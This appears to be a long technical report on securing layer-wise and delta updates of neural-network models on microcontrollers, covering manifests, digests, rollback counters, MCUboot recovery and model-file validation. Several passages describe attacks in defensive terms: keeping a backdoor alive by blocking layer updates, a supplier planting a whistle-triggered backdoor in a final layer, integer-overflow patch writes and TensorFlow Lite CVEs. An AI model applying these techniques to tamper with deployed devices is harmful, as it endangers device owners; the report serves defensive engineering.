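Partial updating isn't harmful in itself. *Why Go Full?* (2024) studies federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a network and a server averages the results. After averaging, the layers work poorly together, a problem the paper calls "layer mismatch". Training and sharing one layer at a time reduced this mismatch. A developer can use the same principle by freezing the layers already on the devices and training the new layer to work with them. The new layer should then fit well, but only on devices that have those same frozen layers.

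A mixture of old and new layers can also perform well yet keep a fault that the new release was meant to remove. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that, in networks that had memorised wrong training labels, returning the final layers to earlier versions had little effect on the memorised answers. This suggests that changing the final layers alone may not remove something a network has learned. If a developer retrains a whole model to remove a backdoor, an attacker who lets only the final layer's update through might leave the backdoor working.

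### Layers that don't fit together

Two layers can also use different formats for the numbers that pass between them. Suppose layer 3 writes its output with a scale of 0.05, and layer 4, from another release, reads it with a scale of 0.1, both with a zero point of 0. Layer 3 stores the value 2.0 as 2.0 ÷ 0.05 = 40. Layer 4 reads the same integer as 40 × 0.1 = 4.0, and every other activation it receives from layer 3 is doubled in the same way.

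Layer 4 then multiplies these activations by its weights, which doubles the sums, but the biases it adds stay the same. This can change the answer. In the following example, layer 4 is the final layer and chooses between two words:

| Word | Correct sum | Bias | Correct score | Doubled sum | Wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| No | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

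The correct answer is "yes", but the mixed model answers "no".

If both biases were zero, the doubled activations would keep the scores in the same order but make the model seem more certain. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Scores of 2 and 1 give the higher one a probability of 73%, while scores of 4 and 2 give it 88%. A machine monitor that treats low confidence as a sign of a fault could then miss the fault.

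A wrong zero point can do more damage. Suppose both layers use a scale of 0.05, but layer 3 encodes its output with a zero point of −128 and layer 4 decodes it with a zero point of 0. Layer 3 stores an inactive feature as −128, and layer 4 decodes it as −6.4 instead of 0, so every feature that should have no effect has a large one.

The developer can avoid these errors by keeping the scale and zero point at each layer boundary fixed across releases, but any values a retrained layer produces outside the old range will then be clipped.

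Scales are only one of the things that layers, and the firmware around them, have to agree on.

| Mismatch | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values | Layer 3 produces 48 values and layer 4 expects 64 | An error if the software checks shapes; otherwise layer 4 also reads 16 unrelated bytes |
| Arrangement of values | Both layers use 64 values but arrange them differently | Wrong answers with no error |
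| Scale or zero point | Layer 3 writes at 0.05 and layer 4 reads at 0.1 | Wrong answers with no error |
| Order of the classes | The new final layer swaps the outputs for "yes" and "no" | Wrong answers with no error |
| Input preprocessing | The firmware prepares the input differently from the training software | Wrong answers with no error |

Only the mismatch in size is likely to stop the model visibly, and even that depends on the software. An interpreter can compare the shapes when it loads the model, but compiled code often has the sizes built in and may read past the end of the data. If the extra bytes lie outside the memory the program is allowed to read, it crashes; otherwise, it treats them as activations.

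The class order is easy to get wrong because the application, not the model, usually contains the names of the words. Checking the number of outputs can detect an added word, but not two words that have traded places. Galindo's TinyMLDelta has a field for a hash of the model's input and output format, which covers shapes and number types. A hash of only those properties would not change if two words were swapped.

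Preprocessing errors affect the first layer. For example, a camera's firmware might convert each pixel to a value from 0 to 1, while the developer trained the new first layer on values from −1 to 1. The firmware then converts a black pixel to 0, which represented mid-grey in training. A range check doesn't catch the error, because every value from 0 to 1 is also between −1 and 1. To prevent this, the developer has to treat the preprocessing code as part of the set that must match, even though it is in the firmware.

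### Four ways to bind layers together

The simplest remedy is to give each layer a version number and have the device refuse lower ones. If layer 4 is at version 2, the device accepts version 3 and refuses version 1, which stops an attacker from restoring an old layer. But the device can't check whether version 3 of layer 4 works with version 2 of layer 5. On a device that starts at release 1, the attacker can still assemble any of the 729 models in the six-layer example.

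The developer can add a signed list of compatible versions. For the six-layer model, the list would have three rows: all layers at version 1, all at version 2 and all at version 3. The device runs the model only if its current layer versions match a row. At one byte per version, the three rows take 18 bytes. The list can also include mixtures that the developer has tested, such as version 3 of the final layer with version 2 of the rest. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz) includes a similar optional field for firmware, which names the versions a device must already have before it can apply an update.

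The list of permitted version combinations has two weaknesses. An attacker can replay an old list that still permits a faulty combination, so the list needs its own sequence number. The device also relies on its record of which version of each layer is installed. If that record shows version 3 but a failed write left version 2 in flash, the check against the list passes even though the model contains the wrong version of that layer.

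A manifest that contains the digest of every layer, changed or not, solves the second problem because the device checks the contents themselves. Suppose a device has release 1, and release 2 changes only layers 4 and 6:

1. The developer tests the complete new model, calculates the digests of all six layers and signs one manifest that contains them.
2. The device verifies the signature and checks that the sequence number is higher than its current one.
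3. The device calculates the digests of the layers it already has. Layers 1, 2, 3 and 5 match the manifest, so it downloads only layers 4 and 6.
4. The device calculates the digests of the two new layers and refuses them if either is wrong.
5. The device switches to the new model only when all six digests match.

If the attacker drops layer 4, the device can't finish the update and stays on release 1. It never runs the old layer 4 with the new layer 6. The attacker can now choose only among the three complete releases, and the sequence number prevents a return to an earlier one. A device that missed release 2 can go directly to release 3, since it downloads every layer that doesn't match.

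The manifest has to tie each layer's digest to that layer's position. If the device only checked that every layer appeared somewhere in the list, an attacker who could write to its flash might swap two layers of the same size. The signed data should also cover the scales, the zero points, the order of the classes and the version of the preprocessing code.

The SUIT manifest format can describe such an update. *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines a "component set" as a group of interdependent components that must be updated together. A manifest can list several components, and its commands can check each one's digest. The developer can therefore list all six layers but include download commands only for those that may have changed. Dependencies between separate manifests are harder to handle because the draft leaves them to another specification.

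The digests take up little space. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so ten layers need 320 bytes of digests. In the LoRaWAN example, the 816-byte layer with a 300-byte manifest took 11 messages. Adding the other nine digests would bring the manifest to about 588 bytes and the total to 14 messages, compared with 450 for the whole model. The three extra messages would add about 20 seconds.

A hash tree reduces the number of digests that the developer has to send. The developer calculates a digest for each layer, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one digest, the root, remains. They sign only the root. To prove that a layer belongs to the release, they send it with the digests needed to calculate the path from it to the root. With eight layers, this takes three digests (96 bytes) instead of eight (256 bytes). With ten layers, it takes up to four (128 bytes) instead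 of ten (320 bytes).

The 192 bytes saved amount to less than two LoRaWAN messages. The proof shows that the new layer is part of release 3, but not that the other nine layers on the device are. To check those, the device has to hash them too, and it can then calculate the root without the extra digests. The tree therefore offers no advantage over one 32-byte digest of the complete model.

Trees are more useful for data with many pieces. A list of digests for 1,024 blocks takes 32,768 bytes, while the tree path for one block takes 320. But a 50,000-byte model divided into 4 KB pages has just 13 pieces, whose digests take 416 bytes. A flat list is usually enough for a model on a microcontroller, and it is easier to program correctly than a tree.

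| Remedy | Signed data for ten layers | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Version number for each layer | 10 bytes | Assemble any mixture by dropping updates |
| List of compatible versions | 10 bytes for each permitted combination | Exploit a difference between the version record and the flash |
| One manifest with every digest | 320 bytes | Keep the device on a complete older release |
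| Hash tree | A 32-byte root, plus up to 128 bytes to prove each new layer | The same, if the device also hashes its other layers |

With one manifest for all layers, an attacker who can block one layer can block the entire release, including fixes in other layers. Some of those fixes would still arrive if the layers were updated separately. But such an attacker could usually block everything anyway, and a partly installed fix may be worse than none.

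### Checking layers that didn't arrive

A device that downloads one layer needs to check every layer against the manifest, including those that passed their checks when they arrived. An older layer may be out of date because an attacker held back its last update, damaged by a failed write, or edited by someone with access to the flash. If the device checked only the new layer, it would find a correct digest in each case, and the assembled model would still be wrong.

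The device therefore has to hash the complete model as it will run. If it finds layers through a table of addresses, it should use that table to read them for the hash. Otherwise it might check the new copy of layer 4 in the spare area while the table still points to the old one. The manifest draft takes the same approach to software in general, requiring a device to validate all loaded images before it runs any of them.

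Hashing the whole model after a one-layer update takes little time. If hashing needs 100 processor cycles per byte, a 64 MHz chip can check 50,000 bytes in about 78 milliseconds. Receiving only one layer saves radio time, but the device must still read the others to compute the hash.

The developer also needs to know which model each device has. In *Uptane*, by Kuppusamy and colleagues, each computer in a car signs a statement of what it has installed. The manufacturer uses the combined statements, called a vehicle version manifest, to find cars with software that may not work together. A microcontroller can similarly report one 32-byte digest of its complete model, authenticated with its own key. If the digest matches no release, the developer knows the device has a mixed or altered model. Reporting version numbers would be less useful because it would repeat any errors in the device's own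 record.

Combining updates from several sources makes these checks more important. Uptane's *Best Practices* recommends that a car have only one active computer distributing updates, because two could install parts of different sets. If a car has two, each should be responsible for different components. The layers of one model on a microcontroller depend on each other too much to be divided this way. But a gateway and a phone app can both deliver layers safely as long as a single manifest determines which ones the device accepts.

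### Delta updates and the wrong base

A delta update depends on its base just as a new layer depends on its neighbours. Suppose a patch turns release 2 into release 3 by replacing 382 bytes in the final layer. If a device applies it to release 1, the resulting model mixes the early layers of release 1 with the final layer of release 3, even though the patch is genuine.

Updates that send selected weights, as in *Deep Partial Updating*, have the same problem. A device that misses one round and installs the next has a combination of weights that the server never tested. The paper mentions sending a full update once or rarely, which would bring all devices back to the same model.

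In *RFC 9124*, Moran and colleagues call the base of a delta update a "precursor image" and list the wrong precursor as a threat. An attacker can send a valid, current update to a device with an unexpected base, and the update may break the device. To prevent this, the manifest for a delta must contain the digest of the base, and the device must be able to authenticate that digest.

They consider it unlikely that applying a genuine delta to the wrong base would produce firmware that works but is vulnerable. That is reasonable for machine code, which usually crashes when bytes are in the wrong places. It is less reassuring for a model, because almost any bytes are valid weights, so a network assembled from the wrong parts will still run and produce outputs.

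For models, the digest of the finished result is just as important as the digest of the base. *RFC 9124* distinguishes the payload, meaning what the developer sends, from the image that the device ends up with. A digest of the payload proves only that the patch is genuine. The instructions for processing a payload may include the digest expected afterwards, but this is optional. A device should perform these steps:

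1. Verify the manifest, which contains the digests of the base, the patch and the finished model.
2. Calculate the digest of the current model. If it differs from the base digest, refuse the patch before downloading it.
3. Download the patch, check its digest and build the new model in a spare slot.
4. Calculate the digest of the complete new model and switch to it only if the digest matches.

The check in step 2 avoids a useless download, and it prevents damage if the device has no spare slot and has to patch the model in place. The check in step 4 also catches errors in the patching program. TinyMLDelta's patch header has 32 bytes for a check value of the base and 32 for one of the target. Each field fits a SHA-256 hash, which would have to replace the current CRC32 checksum before these checks could stop an attacker.

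If an attacker drops the patch from release 1 to release 2, the device will refuse every later patch. The developer should therefore keep a full copy of the latest model available for devices that have missed an update.

The device also has to limit where a patch can write. The final digest covers only the model, so it won't detect a patch that changes something else in flash, such as the firmware. A simple bounds check can fail because of integer overflow. In TinyMLDelta's format, each change has a 32-bit offset and a 16-bit length, and the demonstration model is 66,368 bytes long. A program might add the offset to the length and check that the sum is no more than 66,368. But 32-bit numbers wrap around to zero after 4,294,967,295, so an offset of 4,294,967,200 and a length of 382 add up to 286, which passes. If the program then adds that offset to the slot's address, the address also wraps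 around, and the write begins 96 bytes before the slot.

A safer program first checks that the offset is no more than 66,368, then that the length is no more than 66,368 minus the offset. It should apply the same limits when it reads from the old model, and refuse a patch whose finished model would be larger than the slot. Even signed patches need these checks, because otherwise someone with a key that is valid only for models could use a patch to overwrite firmware.

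### What a supplier can do with one layer

A manufacturer may want a supplier to update part of a model without giving the supplier control of the device. For example, the manufacturer could provide the layers that process sound and let the supplier replace the final layer, which recognises the words. *RFC 9124* requires the device to authenticate the place where it will store an update, so the device can check that the supplier's key is valid for that layer and reject the supplier's updates to anything else.

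This restriction protects the firmware and the other layers, but it does little to limit the model's answers, because the final layer calculates the score for every class. In the 816-byte example with 64 inputs and 12 classes, each class has 64 bytes of weights and a 4-byte bias. The supplier could swap the answers "yes" and "no" by exchanging their values, 136 bytes in total, or make the device ignore one word by lowering its bias far enough. The supplier could also create a backdoor triggered by a feature that the earlier layers already detect, such as a whistle.

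The final layer can't recover information that the earlier layers have discarded. If none of its 64 inputs changes when someone whistles, the supplier can't use that layer to make the device respond to a whistle. This limits which triggers the supplier can use, but not which answers it can force.

Control of an earlier layer can be almost as powerful. If a supplier sets all the weights in a middle layer to zero, that layer and everything after it produce the same output for every sound. The supplier can then adjust the layer's biases to try to select the answer. A shortcut around the layer would let some information through. Zhang and colleagues found that many blocks with shortcuts could take random weights without much loss of accuracy, but a supplier who deliberately chose large values could overwhelm the data from the shortcut.

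The manufacturer gets better protection by approving the complete model. Moran and colleagues describe a device that requires proof of two rights, one to write software and another to qualify it for use, and different organisations can hold them. The supplier would sign the new layer. The manufacturer would then test it with the other layers and sign the manifest containing all the digests, so someone who stole only the supplier's key couldn't install anything.

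Uptane describes a similar choice for rental companies and other owners of large fleets. If the fleet manager alone decides which approved updates go together, an attacker who takes over the manager's server can combine those updates freely. If the car maker also has to approve the combination, the attacker needs both servers. But then neither party can update a car until the other agrees. Under the same rule, if a supplier sent a new layer every week, the manufacturer would have to test and sign a complete model every week, which removes some of the independence that made separate layers attractive.

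## Installing an update, recovering from failure and preventing rollback

A new model that has passed every check may still fail on a device that has never run it, in which case the developer needs the device to return to the old model. A rollback attack also returns the device to an old model, with the same bytes and signature as in a legitimate recovery. The device therefore needs a rule that allows a return while the new model is on trial and forbids it afterwards. This requires a copy of the old model to return to and a security counter, a stored number that can only rise, to block the return once the trial ends.

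### Two slots and a trial start

MCUboot, an open-source bootloader for 32-bit microcontrollers, normally uses two firmware slots. As MCUboot's *Bootloader* explains, the device usually runs firmware only from the primary slot, because the developer built it for that address. The running firmware downloads the new version into the secondary slot and requests a trial. At the next restart, MCUboot checks the new image, swaps the contents of the two slots and starts the new firmware. If the new firmware works, it writes a byte that marks itself as good. If it crashes before doing so, MCUboot finds no mark at the following restart and swaps the slots back. Firmware that hangs doesn't restart the chip, so the device also needs a watchdog, a timer that restarts the chip unless the software keeps resetting the timer.

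MCUboot can instead copy the new image over the old one. This is simpler, but the Zephyr Project warns that it leaves the device with no fallback if the new image won't boot.

Swapping images between slots wears the flash. One of MCUboot's methods moves every piece of the images through a scratch area. Updating a 150 KB image with a 4 KB scratch area erases that area about 38 times, so flash rated for 10,000 erases lasts for about 267 updates. With a 16 KB scratch area, it lasts for about 1,067. Another MCUboot method needs no scratch area.

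A model stored as a data file does not need to be swapped between slots, because the interpreter can read it at any address. The device writes the new model to the free slot, then updates a short record of which slot is active.

Two model slots may fit where two firmware slots don't. Take the earlier 140,000-byte firmware image, which includes a 50,000-byte model, on a chip with 256 KB of flash, or 64 pages of 4 KB:

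- Two slots for the whole firmware need 2 × 35 = 70 pages, which is 6 too many.
- One slot for the 90,000-byte program and two for the model need 22 + 2 × 13 = 48 pages. This leaves 16 pages, or 64 KB, for the bootloader and its records.

The second layout avoids a second copy of the program, so it helps most when the program is large compared with the model. Quantisation also saves space. LeNet-5 has 61,706 parameters, which take 246,824 bytes as floating-point numbers, according to *Efficient Neural Network Deployment for Microcontroller* (2020), so a single copy nearly fills a 256 KB chip. At one byte per parameter, two copies take 123,412 bytes.

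### One slot and a recovery loader

In the second layout, the firmware has only one slot, so the device must erase the old version before writing the new one. A recovery loader, a small program in a separate part of flash, downloads the new version. If power fails between the first erase and the last write, the bootloader finds no valid firmware at restart and starts the recovery loader, which downloads the new version again.

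The device does no useful work during this time, which is at least 2.4 hours for the full 140,000-byte image in the LoRaWAN example. It also can't check the complete image until the old firmware is gone. An attacker who controls a gateway can therefore keep the device in its recovery loader indefinitely by changing one byte of every download, although they can't install bad firmware this way.

A recovery loader that works by radio needs its own network code and signature checks. If these took 55 KB, as in RIOT-ML, they would fill most of the 64 KB left over in the example. Recovery over a cable, which MCUboot calls serial recovery, can use a smaller loader, but someone has to visit the device. NXP's *MCUXpresso SDK Documentation* lists a mode with a single application slot among its additions for March 2026.

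Using a single slot is less risky for the model than for the firmware, because the firmware keeps running during a model update and can replace the recovery loader. A power cut during the write leaves the device without a model but still able to download one. The device also has to download the old model again to return to it.

### Write logs and interrupted writes

Swapping two slots takes many erases and writes, and power can fail during any of them, so MCUboot logs its progress. Writing to flash can turn a 1 into a 0, but only an erase can turn it back. MCUboot therefore can't keep updating one number and instead writes a new record after each step. The table shows how one piece of firmware, called a sector, moves through the scratch area.

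| Last record | Primary slot | Secondary slot | Scratch area | What MCUboot does after a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Old | New | Empty or incomplete | Copies the new sector to the scratch area |
| 1 | Old | Erased or incomplete | New | Copies the old sector to the secondary slot |
| 2 | Erased or incomplete | Old | New | Copies the new sector to the primary slot |
| 3 | New | Old | No longer needed | Moves on to the next sector |

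Flash always holds a complete copy of both the old sector and the new one. MCUboot finishes an interrupted swap before it starts any firmware, so the device never runs a mix of the two versions.

A device that updates single layers can use a simpler log, in which each entry lists the addresses of all the layers in one version. Suppose version 8 of a six-layer model changes layers 4 and 6:

1. The device writes both new layers to spare pages, leaves the old ones in place and checks the digest of the complete new model.
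2. It adds one entry to the log, with the version number, six addresses and a checksum.
3. At each restart, it reads the last complete entry and uses the layers listed there.

If power fails during step 1, the last entry still describes version 7, so the device runs version 7. If power fails during step 2, the new entry's checksum is wrong, so the device ignores that entry and runs version 7. Once the entry is complete, the device runs version 8. A single entry updates both layers 4 and 6, so a power cut can't produce a model with mixed versions, as it could if each layer had its own entry.

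Each entry takes 32 bytes, with 4 bytes for each address, the version number and the checksum, so a 4 KB page holds 128 entries. When the page is full, the device starts a new one and erases the old page only after the new page has a complete entry. The device must still verify the whole model against its signed manifest.

### Security counters

Each signed update includes a counter value, and the device stores a minimum. It refuses any update whose value is below that minimum.

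The MCUboot documentation recommends keeping this counter separate from the release number. The release number rises with every release, but the counter has to rise only when a release fixes a security flaw. Suppose releases 6 and 7 both have counter 3, and release 8, which removes a backdoor, has counter 4. A device on release 7 can go back to 6 if 7 performs poorly, but once the device's minimum counter is 4, it refuses both 6 and 7. Before then, an attacker can also move a device from 7 to 6, unless the device checks the manifest sequence number as well.

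Trusted Firmware-M, security software for Arm microcontrollers, derived the security counter from the release number by default. Yates, in *split security counter from version*, reports that this stopped counter updates from working once the release number passed 0.0.1024.

Ban's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* requires that only trusted software can raise the counter, that nothing can lower it, that it stops at its maximum instead of returning to zero, and that it keeps its value without power for the life of the device. Some chips can store the counter in one-time-programmable bits, each of which can change only once. If each increase uses one bit, 64 bits allow 64 increases. MCUboot once checked this limit only after permanently installing an update, so a device that couldn't raise the counter any further failed to boot. Hadasz corrected this in *Fixed security counter overflow*.

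Ordinary flash protects the counter poorly because software can erase and rewrite it. An attacker with access to flash can save the counter's page while the minimum version is 3 and restore it later, together with the old model. A message authentication code on the page doesn't prevent this, because the saved copy has a valid code too.

Ban accepts a simpler method, in which the bootloader compares the new image's counter with the active image's, if the active image is in the chip's own flash and the bootloader trusts the running software. MCUboot's *Add downgrade prevention for swaps* takes this approach for devices without special counter storage. But an attacker who takes over the running software may be able to replace the active image with an old one, along with its counter. The method is also unsuitable for models on a removable SD card.

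A firmware counter doesn't protect a separately stored model. Suppose the firmware's minimum is 5 and an attacker sends model version 7, which has a backdoor. The bootloader compares the firmware's counter with 5, and the check passes because the firmware hasn't changed. Ban recommends a separate counter for each image that the developer can update independently. The firmware could instead contain a minimum value for the model, but then every security fix to the model would also need a firmware update.

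Giving each layer its own counter follows the same principle but works badly for two reasons. Six counters sharing 64 one-time bits could rise only ten times each. A power cut while the device is raising them could also leave it rejecting some layers of version 7 and accepting others. One counter for the whole model, in the manifest that binds its layers together, avoids both problems.

### Installing version 8 beside version 7

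Suppose a device runs version 7 from model slot A, and its stored minimum for the model is 3. Version 8 has counter 4.

1. The device verifies the manifest, checks that 4 is not below 3, downloads version 8 into slot B and checks its digest.
2. It writes a record that slot B is ready for a trial.
3. It writes a record that the trial has started, then starts the interpreter with version 8.
4. It runs version 8 on stored test inputs and compares the answers with the expected ones.
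5. If they match, it writes a record that version 8 is confirmed.
6. At the next restart, the bootloader finds the confirmation and raises the minimum to 4. From then on, the device refuses version 7.

| Power fails while the device is | What it runs next |
|---|---|
| Erasing slot B or writing version 8 | Version 7, and it continues or restarts the download |
| Writing the "ready" record | Version 7 if the record is incomplete, otherwise version 8 on trial |
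| Writing the "trial started" record | Version 8 on trial if the record is incomplete, otherwise version 7 |
| Running the tests | Version 7 |
| Writing the "confirmed" record | Version 7 if the record is incomplete, otherwise version 8 |
| Raising the minimum | Version 8, and the bootloader tries again if the minimum is still 3 |

A power cut during the tests makes the device abandon a working model. The developer can allow a few more attempts, which a device with an unreliable power supply will probably need.

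Running the test inputs checks whether the model works with this device's interpreter and memory, which a digest can't do. One second of raw sound takes 32,000 bytes (16,000 samples of two bytes each). If the firmware reduces each second to 490 one-byte values before running the network, 24 prepared examples take 11,760 bytes, or three pages. At 50 milliseconds each, the device can test them all in 1.2 seconds. The examples can stay on the device, so a new model needs only new expected scores, 24 × 12 = 288 bytes, which the developer should sign together with the model. Prepared examples skip the preprocessing code, so at least one test should start from raw sound. A set this small can detect a badly broken model but not a drop in accuracy from 96% to 93%.

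New firmware should also contact the update server before confirming itself, to show that its radio works. However, an attacker can force the device back to the old firmware by jamming the radio during every trial. A model-only update doesn't change the radio code, so the device can confirm it using local tests alone.

### When the counter rises too early or never

If the device raised the minimum counter to 4 before the tests and version 8 then failed, it would reject version 7, whose counter is 3, even though version 7 works and is still in flash.

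MCUboot had a fault that could make it raise the security counter before new firmware was confirmed. It normally waited for confirmation, but it identified a pending trial by checking whether it had just exchanged the slots. If a power cut interrupted the exchange, MCUboot finished it after restarting, then cleared that information and raised the counter immediately. Altenbach explains the fault in an April 2025 pull request, *Only update the security counter for confirmed images*, and warns that it could leave the device unusable if the new firmware was faulty. The corrected version checks for the confirmation mark itself. MCUboot's simulator had missed the fault because both test images had the same counter value. A companion change, *Use non-equal security counters when testing upgrades*, gave them different values.

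If the counter never rises, version 8 works normally, but the minimum stays at 3 and an attacker can bring back the backdoor by sending version 7. The counter may not rise if the developer forgets to give version 8 a higher counter, or if the device never restarts after confirmation. Ban notes that raising the counter after a health check may take a second restart. A device that normally runs for months should therefore restart deliberately once it has confirmed a security fix.

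### Returning to an old model

Suppose the minimum is already 4 when the developer finds that version 8 often misses the word "stop". The developer can sign version 7's weights again as version 9 with counter 4. The device accepts version 9 but still refuses the original manifest for version 7. An attacker can't do the same without the signing key.

If the old weights are still in slot A, the device only needs the new manifest. That takes three LoRaWAN messages instead of 450. The device should then test and confirm version 9 like any other update.

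In this example, returning to the old weights also restores the backdoor that version 8 removed. The developer has to decide which fault is worse, or retrain the model to fix both. Keeping the counter low in case version 7 proves useful again would let an attacker reinstall version 7 and its backdoor.

### Withheld updates

A counter can't help a device that never receives version 8, because version 7 still meets the minimum.

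An expiry time in the manifest limits how long this can last, provided an attacker can't tamper with the device's clock. Moran and colleagues require a local clock to keep increasing through power cuts and updates, and a remote source to authenticate the time it sends. They also advise leaving the expiry time off the last release if the company will stop issuing updates. Even with a reliable clock, warning the owner when a model expires is usually safer than stopping the device, because an attacker could otherwise shut down a machine monitor by jamming its radio until its model expired.

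The update server can also broadcast a short signed statement of the latest version every day. With a 64-byte signature, the statement fits in one LoRaWAN message. Each statement needs a higher number than the last. If the device hasn't received a new one for two weeks, it can warn that something may be blocking its updates. The server should sign them with a separate key that can't approve models, since that key has to be available every day.

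### Updates on interrupted power

A device that harvests its energy may lose power many times during one update. In *Intermittent OTA Code Update Framework for Tiny Energy Harvesting Devices*, Wei, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed a method that saves the update's progress. When power runs low, the device saves the processor's registers and the part of the update held in RAM, and it later continues from there. Restarting takes about 67.5 millijoules with FLoRa and 2.5 with this method, according to their figures, which *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* repeats.

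With a 10-millifarad capacitor, their method finished the update in about 1,350 milliseconds, while FLoRa never finished. If the capacitor is charged to 3.6 volts, it stores about 65 millijoules (½ × 0.010 × 3.6² joules), slightly less than FLoRa needs for one restart. The test therefore suited their method very well. *FLoRa* (Sun, Ni and colleagues, 2023) mainly aimed to make updates over LoRa radio more reliable and energy-efficient.

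Saving progress can take more energy than receiving the data again. *Energy-aware Incremental OTA Update for Flash-based Batteryless IoT Devices* (Wei, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that saving a packet to flash takes 216 microjoules, while resending it over Bluetooth takes 65.6. In their design, the device saves nothing and the server keeps track of its progress. Over LoRaWAN, it makes sense for the device to save its progress. At 3 volts, the beehive monitor described earlier uses about 135 millijoules to receive each message, more than 600 times the energy needed to save it.

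Grouping changes that belong to the same segment of flash reduces the number of erases. In a test that updated a model's weights, an ordinary delta update sent 10,767 bytes and rewrote segments 60 times, while a method that groups changes sent 11,108 bytes and needed 19 rewrites. By the study's energy figures, sending the extra bytes takes about 0.09 millijoules and avoiding the rewrites saves 8.9. But the device changes its firmware in place, so it keeps no old version to return to. If power fails after the device erases a segment, a delta is no longer enough, and the server has to send the whole segment.

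*AERO* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with updates that arrive while the device is working. It represents the firmware as a graph of tasks and marks those that must change together. If the device is already running that part of the graph, it finishes that part with the old version before updating. Otherwise, it can't enter that part until all the new tasks are in place.

In a simulation based on measurements from a Texas Instruments microcontroller and recorded solar power, AERO produced no errors in six update scenarios. A method that applied changes immediately had an error rate of up to 98.3%, reached while updating a heart-rate model. The 2024 framework by Wei, Pan and colleagues also produced no errors but took longer to complete the updates.

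In one simulated AERO scenario, a 292-byte update changes the final layer of a 50,632-byte LeNet-5. The standard version of that layer has 850 parameters, so the update must have replaced a smaller layer or only some of the layer's code and weights. The simulation assumes that all packets have already arrived, and AERO's packet format has no field for a signature or release number. A secure system would have to verify the complete update before AERO installed any of it.

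### Releasing the model in stages

A fault may appear only on certain boards or in certain homes, so the developer should release a model in stages. They might start with their own devices, then move to 1% of the fleet, 10%, and finally all of it. Each group should be a random sample that includes every type of board and supported firmware version. If a fault affects one device in 200, a group of 100 has a 39% chance of containing at least one affected device, and a group of 1,000 has a 99% chance. Broadcasting the model separately to each group takes more radio time than a single broadcast to the whole fleet.

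Releasing an update in stages delays security fixes for later groups. Someone with a device in the first group may be able to compare versions 7 and 8 and find the flaw while most devices still have it. The developer may need to shorten the stages for an urgent fix.

The developer can wait until the end of the release to raise the counter. Version 8 first goes out with counter 3. Once it has worked across the fleet, the developer signs a new manifest for the same model with counter 4. Until then, an authenticated command can return any device to the copy of version 7 in its other slot. An attacker may also be able to restore version 7 on a device, but that device is then no more exposed than those still waiting for version 8.

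Before starting the release, the developer should decide which results will stop it automatically. The table compares devices on version 8 with similar devices still on version 7.

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| More failed trials than expected | The model needs too much memory or gives wrong test answers |
| More restarts | The new model exposes a bug in the firmware |
| Fewer devices report to the server | The batteries are running down or the devices have stopped working |
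| Slower answers or higher energy use | An operator runs badly on one type of board |
| A change in how often the model gives each answer | The model is less accurate |

Lower accuracy is the hardest of these problems to confirm, because nothing crashes and the devices have no correct answers to compare against. If version 7 reports the word "stop" 40 times a day on average and version 8 reports it 28 times, version 8 may be missing the word, or version 7 may have been detecting it when nobody said it. A device with two model slots can run both versions on the same sounds for a while and report how often their outputs differ. This roughly doubles the energy used for inference, and the developer still needs some labelled recordings to tell which version is more accurate.

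Counting a model's answers is a poor health check for machinery monitors because real faults are rare, so a model that never raises an alarm could look healthy for months. Including a recording of a known fault in the stored test inputs would reveal the problem before the device confirmed the update.

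## Limiting the harm a bad model can do

A bad model can pass every signature check, trial and staged release, for instance if it has a backdoor that no test triggers. The harm it does then depends on what it can reach. A keyword spotter that can only report one of 12 words is less dangerous than one whose updates can also change the code that handles the microphone and radio.

### What the update contains

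If an update contains only weights, the firmware still decides which operators run, how much memory they use and where they write their results. An attacker can usually do no more than make the network give wrong answers. The exceptions are operators that use stored numbers as positions in an array. In 2020, Google fixed a flaw of this kind in TensorFlow Lite's segment-sum operator, which adds up groups of values. A model with negative group numbers could make the operator write outside its output array.

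An update that also describes the network gives an attacker more to work with, and machine code gives them the most.

| Contents of the update | Harm if the firmware has no bugs | Further harm if it has |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Wrong answers | Occasionally, writes outside an array |
| Network description and weights | Wrong answers, slow runs, too little memory | The attacker's own code, run through a flaw in the interpreter |
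| Code for a virtual machine | The same, plus misuse of any function the firmware offers it | Escape from the virtual machine |
| Machine code | Anything the processor allows | None, because the attacker already has full control |

A developer who only retrains the same network can keep the network's description in the firmware and accept nothing but weights of the right length. But any change to the network's structure then needs a firmware update.

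### Malformed model files

A TensorFlow Lite file keeps its arrays in a numbered list, and each operator refers to its inputs and outputs by number. Some operators have optional inputs, and the file marks a missing one with −1. Until September 2020, TensorFlow Lite accepted −1 for every input and output, including required ones. The interpreter then looked for an entry just before the start of the list and could read or write memory outside the list. This flaw, CVE-2020-15211, gave an attacker limited power because the position was always the same. CVE-2022-23561 was more serious because a crafted model could overwrite the records that track free memory and, under some conditions, write to an address of the attacker's choice.

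Other flaws came from the same kind of integer overflow that can defeat the bounds check on a patch. If a file declares an array of 65,536 by 65,537 bytes, a 32-bit calculation gives its size as 65,536 bytes. A program that doesn't check for overflow reserves that much memory and then writes far past the end.

Those catalogue entries are for TensorFlow Lite, which runs on phones and computers. TensorFlow Lite Micro reads the same files but has its own loader and memory manager, so a developer has to find out which flaws apply to it. The consequences may be worse on a microcontroller, because many microcontrollers run everything with full access, while a phone's operating system confines a hijacked app to its own memory.

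The device should verify the signature first, so that strangers' files never reach the interpreter. These further checks protect it from a thief with the model key or a careless supplier:

| Part of the file | Check before loading |
|---|---|
| Total size | It matches the manifest and fits the slot |
| Offsets | Each offset and length stays inside the file, without overflow |
| Array numbers | Each refers to a real entry, with −1 only for optional inputs |
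| Shapes | The calculated size doesn't overflow and matches the stored data |
| Operators | Each is one the product needs, in a supported version |
| Memory and running time | The model fits the arena and stays under a set number of operations |
| Inputs and outputs | Their sizes and types match what the application expects |

FlatBuffers, the library behind the file format, includes a program that checks offsets, but it can't distinguish optional inputs from required ones. The developer can also leave unused operators out of the firmware, which saves flash and removes any flaws in them.

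### Giving a supplier limited authority

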